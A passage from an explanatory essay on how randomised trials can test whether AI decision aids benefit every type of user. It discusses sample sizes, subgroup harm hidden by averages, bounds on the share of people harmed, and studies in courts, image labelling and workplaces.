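These results are indirect because no live users took part. The researchers estimated people's answers and confidence from a pilot study of 500 images, then used their own model of trust to simulate when people would follow the AI. The experiment therefore shows how well the system would work if that model were right, but it doesn't test the model itself.

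The comparison with the standard AI is also uneven. The researchers stopped training the individual models early, at around human accuracy, to leave room for people to contribute. The combined system was then almost 13 points more accurate on its own than the standard AI. Some of its advantage may come from better advice rather than greater trust, so a fairer test would compare it with a single AI of the same accuracy.

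A user gains from the advice only if the AI is more accurate than she is on the cases that make her unsure. If she is more accurate, the advice harms her, and the harm grows with her trust in it. A user who is never unsure gains nothing, even if she is often wrong, because the system is designed to agree with her. More trust can therefore raise the average gain while making things worse for users who would have been right to ignore the advice. The simulation varied how confident people had to be before they relied on themselves, but its results give only average accuracy, so they don't show whether every type of user would gain.

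## How to test for uplift with real users

Anchoring, double counting and misplaced trust can each make a helpful system harmful, and a designer can't tell from theory how strongly they will affect real users. Researchers can find out by running a trial that gives the system to some people at random and lets the others choose alone. To test for uplift, the trial also needs an outcome measure that reflects what users value, user types that the researchers define in advance, and enough people of each type.

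### Designing the trial

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in a court. In some cases the judge saw a score estimating the risk of releasing the defendant before trial, and in the others the judge decided without it. Seeing the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made them less accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, also concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

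Without random assignment, the evidence on these scores is hard to interpret. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, summarise four earlier studies. Two found that the share of defendants released without requiring money rose by 20 and 11 percentage points, and that defendants missed court no more often. Another found that missed court dates fell from 30% to 24%, and the last found that they eventually rose. Some of these courts had introduced the score alongside other reforms, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate its effect.

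The trial also had missing outcomes, because when a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment still allows a comparison. Suppose judges see the score in 1,000 cases and don't see it in another 1,000. Without the score, they release 600 defendants without cash bail, of whom 500 behave well and 100 do not. With the score, they release 560, of whom 480 behave well and 80 do not.

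Nobody knows how many defendants would have behaved well if released, but random assignment makes that number about the same in both groups. So judges must have required unnecessary bail from about 20 more people when they had the score than when they didn't. They also released 20 fewer people who went on to misbehave.

Whether the score helped a judge in this example depends on how she weighs the two errors. If she thinks they are equally bad, the score made no difference. If she thinks unnecessary bail is half as bad as a harmful release, the score helped her, and if she thinks unnecessary bail is twice as bad, the score hurt her. The method of Ben-Michael and colleagues lets researchers choose the weight, but to test for uplift they would have to use each judge's own weight.

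Researchers also need to sort users into types by something they can measure before the trial starts. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer-service agents at Alibaba, divided the agents into five groups by their earlier customer ratings. The lowest-rated group had an AI usage rate of 39.3%, compared with 18.3% for the highest-rated group.

The experiment estimated both the effect of having access to the AI and the effect of using it. The effect of access is what matters for uplift, because people decide how much to use a system. If using the AI helped top and bottom agents equally, access would help the top agents less than half as much as the bottom ones. Researchers would then need between four and five times as many top agents as bottom agents to detect the gain.

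Users' behaviour during the trial is a poor basis for sorting them into types. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 318 university students. Students who engaged little with an AI assistant did not improve significantly, and in some cases did worse than comparable students in the control group. But students can only show how they engage with an assistant once they have it. Those who ignore it may be less motivated, and might have done just as badly without it. Researchers could avoid this problem by predicting engagement from something they measured in both groups before the trial.

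### An average that hides a harmed tenth

Suppose a trial includes two types of user. Everyone makes one choice, and success means choosing the item she values most.

| Type | Share of users | Success alone | Success with the system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| B | 10% | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| Everyone | 100% | 60% | 67% | +7 |

With 1,000 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain would run from about 3 to 11 points. Researchers who looked only at the average would report a clear success, even though a tenth of users did much worse.

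If they had recorded each person's type, they would probably have noticed the harm. With about 100 type B users in each arm, the interval for their loss would run from about 6 to 34 points. But if type B users lost only 5 points, the interval would run from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 9, so the trial could not show whether the system helped or harmed these users.

Testing for uplift in small types therefore takes many more participants than a typical trial would include. To have an 80% chance of confirming a gain from 60% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 1,160 people of that type in each arm. If the type makes up a tenth of the population and they recruit at random, they need about 11,600 people per arm. Recruiting more heavily from small types would reduce the total.

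A trial establishes uplift only if it shows a gain for every type of user. Clear gains for nine types and an unclear result for the tenth are not enough, because the tenth type may do worse with the system. Finding no significant loss for any type is not enough either, since a small trial could easily miss one.

Requiring every comparison to pass protects against false claims of uplift. If even one type of user does not gain, that type's comparison will pass at most 5% of the time, so the trial will wrongly report uplift at most 5% of the time, however many types there are. But the requirement also makes real uplift hard to confirm. With ten types and an 80% chance of confirming each one's gain, the chance of confirming all ten is only 11%. Raising this to 80% would take about 2,500 people of each type in each arm, or 50,000 people altogether.

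Searching many types of user for one that the system harms can produce false positives. If a system made no difference to any of 20 types, there would be a 64% chance that at least one showed a statistically significant loss by luck. Researchers who find a loss this way should correct for the number of types they examined or repeat the trial with users of that type.

### Gains for types, for people and on every occasion

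Uplift means that each type of user gains on average. A designer might want to make the stronger promise that each person gains on average, or even that nobody ever does worse. Trials can test whether each type gains and, with enough repetition, whether each person does. They can almost never confirm that nobody ever does worse.

To find out whether one person gains from the system, researchers can have her make many choices with it and many without it, in random order. Confirming a rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% would take about 60 choices in each condition, and a rise from 60% to 65% would take more than 1,100. By then, she might be tired or have learned from the system, which would change how well she does alone.

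Once someone has made a choice with the system, nobody can observe her making the same choice for the first time without it, so repeating the test can't show what she would have chosen alone on that occasion.

In *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022), this problem leads to limits on how many people a change could have harmed. Suppose a share a of people succeed alone and a share s succeed with the system. Call a person harmed if she would have succeeded alone but fails with the system. The share of people harmed must then be

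at least max(0, a − s) and at most min(a, 1 − s)

If the success rate falls by 10 points, at least 10% of people must have been harmed. Everyone who was harmed would have succeeded alone but fails with the system, so the share harmed can't exceed the share who would succeed alone or the share who fail with the system.

The limits on the share of users harmed are often far apart. If half of users succeed with the system and half succeed without it, the system may have harmed nobody, or it may have harmed half of them and helped the other half. If each user's two results were independent, a quarter would be harmed and the average effect would still be zero.

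These are the narrowest limits that the two success rates allow. If researchers know people's types, they can calculate limits for each type and average them. In the trial with the harmed tenth, the overall success rates imply that between 0% and 33% of people were harmed. Knowing the types raises the lower limit to 2% but leaves the upper one at 33%.

Kallus also analysed a French trial of support for unemployed people. Slightly more people returned to work within six months with public counselling than with private counselling. The overall success rates were compatible with a switch from private to public harming nobody. But once he took people's characteristics into account, the lower limit on the share of people harmed was above zero, even allowing for sampling error. Some people who would have found work with private counselling must therefore have stayed unemployed with public counselling.

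When the analysis accounts for types, the lower limit on the share of users harmed is above zero only if some type does worse on average with the system. If a system achieves uplift, the lower limit is zero, so it is possible that nobody was harmed. To prove this, the upper limit would also have to be zero, which happens only if, for every type, either nobody succeeds alone or everybody succeeds with the system.

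When Alice used the algorithm with the ranking 1, 3, 2, her success rate rose from 66.5% to 74.0%. A trial that measured those two rates could only show that she was harmed on between 0% and 26% of trips. The earlier figure of 6% came from the Mallows model with the added assumption that her noisy ranking would have been the same with and without the algorithm.

### Harm from a missing option

Researchers can estimate harm more precisely when a system gives users a short list of options, because they can see when the right option is missing. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that show people a few possible labels for an image and require them to pick one. Harm occurs when someone who labelled an image correctly alone would have got it wrong with the system.

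The simplest estimate of harm assumes that anyone who would pick the right label from the full list would also pick it from a shorter list that includes it. The system then harms a person exactly when she would have been right alone and its list leaves out the right label. Researchers can estimate how often this happens without exposing anyone to the system, by having people label images alone and checking which labels the system would have shown.

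No experiment can verify this assumption, because it compares two versions of the same person's choice. Researchers can test a weaker one, that people are on average at least as accurate with a shorter list that contains the right label. The weaker assumption gives limits instead of a single figure:

- The lower limit is the share of cases in which the person is right alone and the right label is missing.
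- The upper limit adds the cases in which she is wrong alone and the right label is on the list.

For Alice, these limits are 6% and 36%. The upper limit is higher than the 26% from a trial because it uses only her unaided choices.

Straitouri and colleagues then developed a way to choose how short a list can be without harming people in more than, say, 1% of cases. The method measures harm in a sample of past cases and adds a margin for the sample's size. For a 1% limit, it needs at least 99 past cases, even if none of them involved harm.

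They tested the method on distorted images with 16 possible labels, using the simple estimate of harm. Every system that shortened the lists caused some harm. The systems with the highest average accuracy harmed people in more than 1% of cases, so a designer who set a 1% limit would have had to accept lower accuracy.

A limit on harm does not guarantee uplift, since even showing users the full list of options meets it. The limit is also an average, so harm in 1% of all cases could mean harm in 10% of cases for a tenth of users. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that controlling only the average could leave large differences between demographic groups.

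### Experiments with shortened lists and tasks

In the earlier image-labelling experiment for *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, 2,751 people gave 194,407 labels. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time. Some participants had to pick from the system's list of labels, while others could choose "Other" and give a different label. At every competitive setting of the system, people who had to pick from the list were more accurate than those who could choose "Other".

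The advantage of shorter lists also held among participants of similar competence, except on easy images. This supports the assumption that a shorter list makes choosing easier as long as it contains the right label. But it doesn't show whether each competence group would still gain once lists that omit the right label are counted.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered randomised trial of lists of possible answers that grow longer when the model is less certain. People were more accurate with these than with fixed-length lists that were equally likely to contain the right answer. The comparison helps in choosing between the two kinds of list, but it can't establish uplift, because both groups had a list.

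Lists of this kind come with a guarantee about coverage, the share of cases in which the right answer is on the list. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that it is unclear how these guarantees relate to people's goals and strategies. They propose a framework for judging how useful the lists are for decisions and describe several ways people might use them.

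Coverage is also an average. A system could include the right answer 99% of the time for nine tenths of its users and 59% of the time for the rest, and still have 95% coverage overall. If people in the smaller group found the right answer 60% of the time alone, they could not do better with the system, however well they chose from its list.

In a more recent experiment, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play ten rounds each of a game about fighting a wildfire. At each step, players chose a burning tile to extinguish on a map of 100 tiles. An AI scored the burning tiles, and players could choose only those whose scores were close enough to the best one. The researchers varied how close the scores had to be. At the loosest setting, players could choose any burning tile, which gave the unaided baseline.

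At the best setting, players' average reward was about 30% higher than when they played alone, and 2.3% higher than the AI's. The reward was a penalty for each tile that caught fire, so they lost roughly 30% fewer tiles than when they played alone. The 2.3% gain over the AI is less certain because the researchers used the same data to pick the best of many settings and to measure its advantage, which tends to exaggerate that advantage.

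The whole distribution of rewards also improved. The share of games reaching any given reward level was at least as large with the system as without it. This is a stronger result than a higher average, but it doesn't establish uplift. Suppose half the players would score 40 alone and the other half 60. If the system raised the first half to 70 and lowered the second to 50, the distribution would improve even though half the players did worse. Straitouri and colleagues designed the system to maximise the average, and they note that high-stakes uses would also require attention to safety and fairness.

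*Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that a system with good average results can leave some users worse off. In the experiment, 800 people assigned patients to appointments in a fictional hospital. Each task had 20 patients, and participants had two minutes to arrange appointments that the patients were likely to attend. An algorithm first assigned the patients it was most confident about and left the rest to the participant. Participants therefore had fewer patients to assign, but the algorithm did not narrow the options for each one.

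On average, results were best when the algorithm assigned two patients and left 18 to the participant. But the most successful 40% of participants did best without help, assigning all 20 themselves, so the setting with the best average made their results worse. The middle 20% did best with 15 patients, and no setting reliably improved the results of the bottom 40%.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues sorted participants into these groups using the same results they then compared. Some participants may have reached the top group partly because they got lucky on the tasks they did alone, which would exaggerate how well that group does without help. A separate skill test beforehand would have avoided this. The researchers also deliberately gave the algorithm less accurate information than the participants had, so the loss for skilled people might disappear with a better algorithm.

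### Who gains and who loses at work

In several workplace studies, the people who did well alone gained the least. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews a field study of 5,172 customer-support agents, whose productivity rose by 15% on average with an AI assistant. Most of the gains went to less experienced and less skilled agents. The most experienced agents gained less, and the quality of their work sometimes fell. Whether they were better off overall depends on how they weigh speed against quality.

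The same review reports that AI tools that write up doctors' notes saved time mainly for doctors who had been slow at documentation and did little for the efficient ones. In a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, AI tools slowed down experienced programmers working on code they knew well. Coding tools change so quickly that this result may not hold for newer ones, but a trial that recruited only beginners could have missed the slowdown.

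Skilled users sometimes gain the most from AI. *AI and jobs* (2025), another review, describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, who worked with or without an AI chatbot. Skilled agents benefited most. Less skilled agents took longer on their tasks because the chatbot had filtered out uninterested customers and left them with harder cases. The review suggests that experts benefit more when AI takes over part of the work, and novices benefit more when it helps them in real time.

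The slower times do not prove that the chatbot made less skilled agents worse at selling, because those agents were dealing with different customers. A fair comparison would include every customer originally assigned to each agent, even those the chatbot filtered out. With only 40 agents, any skill group would also be small.

Even in a careful comparison, a difference between two groups' gains does not show that both gained. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people with less education gained more from an AI assistant than people with more education. They gained 0.38 standard deviations more in writing and 0.39 more in content. The AI also narrowed the gap in how often the two groups identified the root cause of a problem, from about 15 percentage points to 4.

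The gap between two education groups can narrow by 11 points because the lower-scoring group gains 20 and the other gains 9, or because the lower-scoring group gains 5 and the other loses 6. Only the first case is uplift. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to compare each education group with its own unaided control group.

### When there is no correct choice

Most of these experiments had an outside standard of success, such as the correct label for an image or the number of tiles saved from a fire. A film service has no such standard, because the right film depends on the viewer. If a shorter list leads viewers to choose different films, it may have corrected a mistake or caused one.

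Researchers could ask people to rank the films first, but those rankings may contain the same errors the system is meant to prevent. The sushi study avoided this problem by simulating the errors, which a trial with real choices can't do.

Another option is to ask people how much they enjoyed what they chose. Uplift compares each type only with itself, so it wouldn't matter if Alice gave higher ratings than Bob for the same amount of enjoyment. But the system might change the ratings without changing the enjoyment. If it showed someone only two films to choose from, she might rate her choice highly because she didn't know what she had missed.

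A third approach is to observe a user's unaided choices repeatedly and treat the most common one as her favourite. In the Mallows model, a user choosing alone picks her favourite more often than any other item. With three items and an accuracy of 1, she has an 85% chance of picking her true favourite in at least five of nine independent attempts. This approach works only if her errors are random. If a misleading trailer puts her off her favourite film every time, her most common choice will be the wrong one, and a system that corrected the mistake would appear to harm her.

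Uncertain tastes also make it harder to sort people into types. Suppose a system raises Alices' success rate by 10 points and lowers Bobs' by 5. If 40% of the people researchers classify as Bobs are really Alices, that group will gain 1 point on average. A larger trial would measure that gain more precisely, but the real Bobs would still be worse off.
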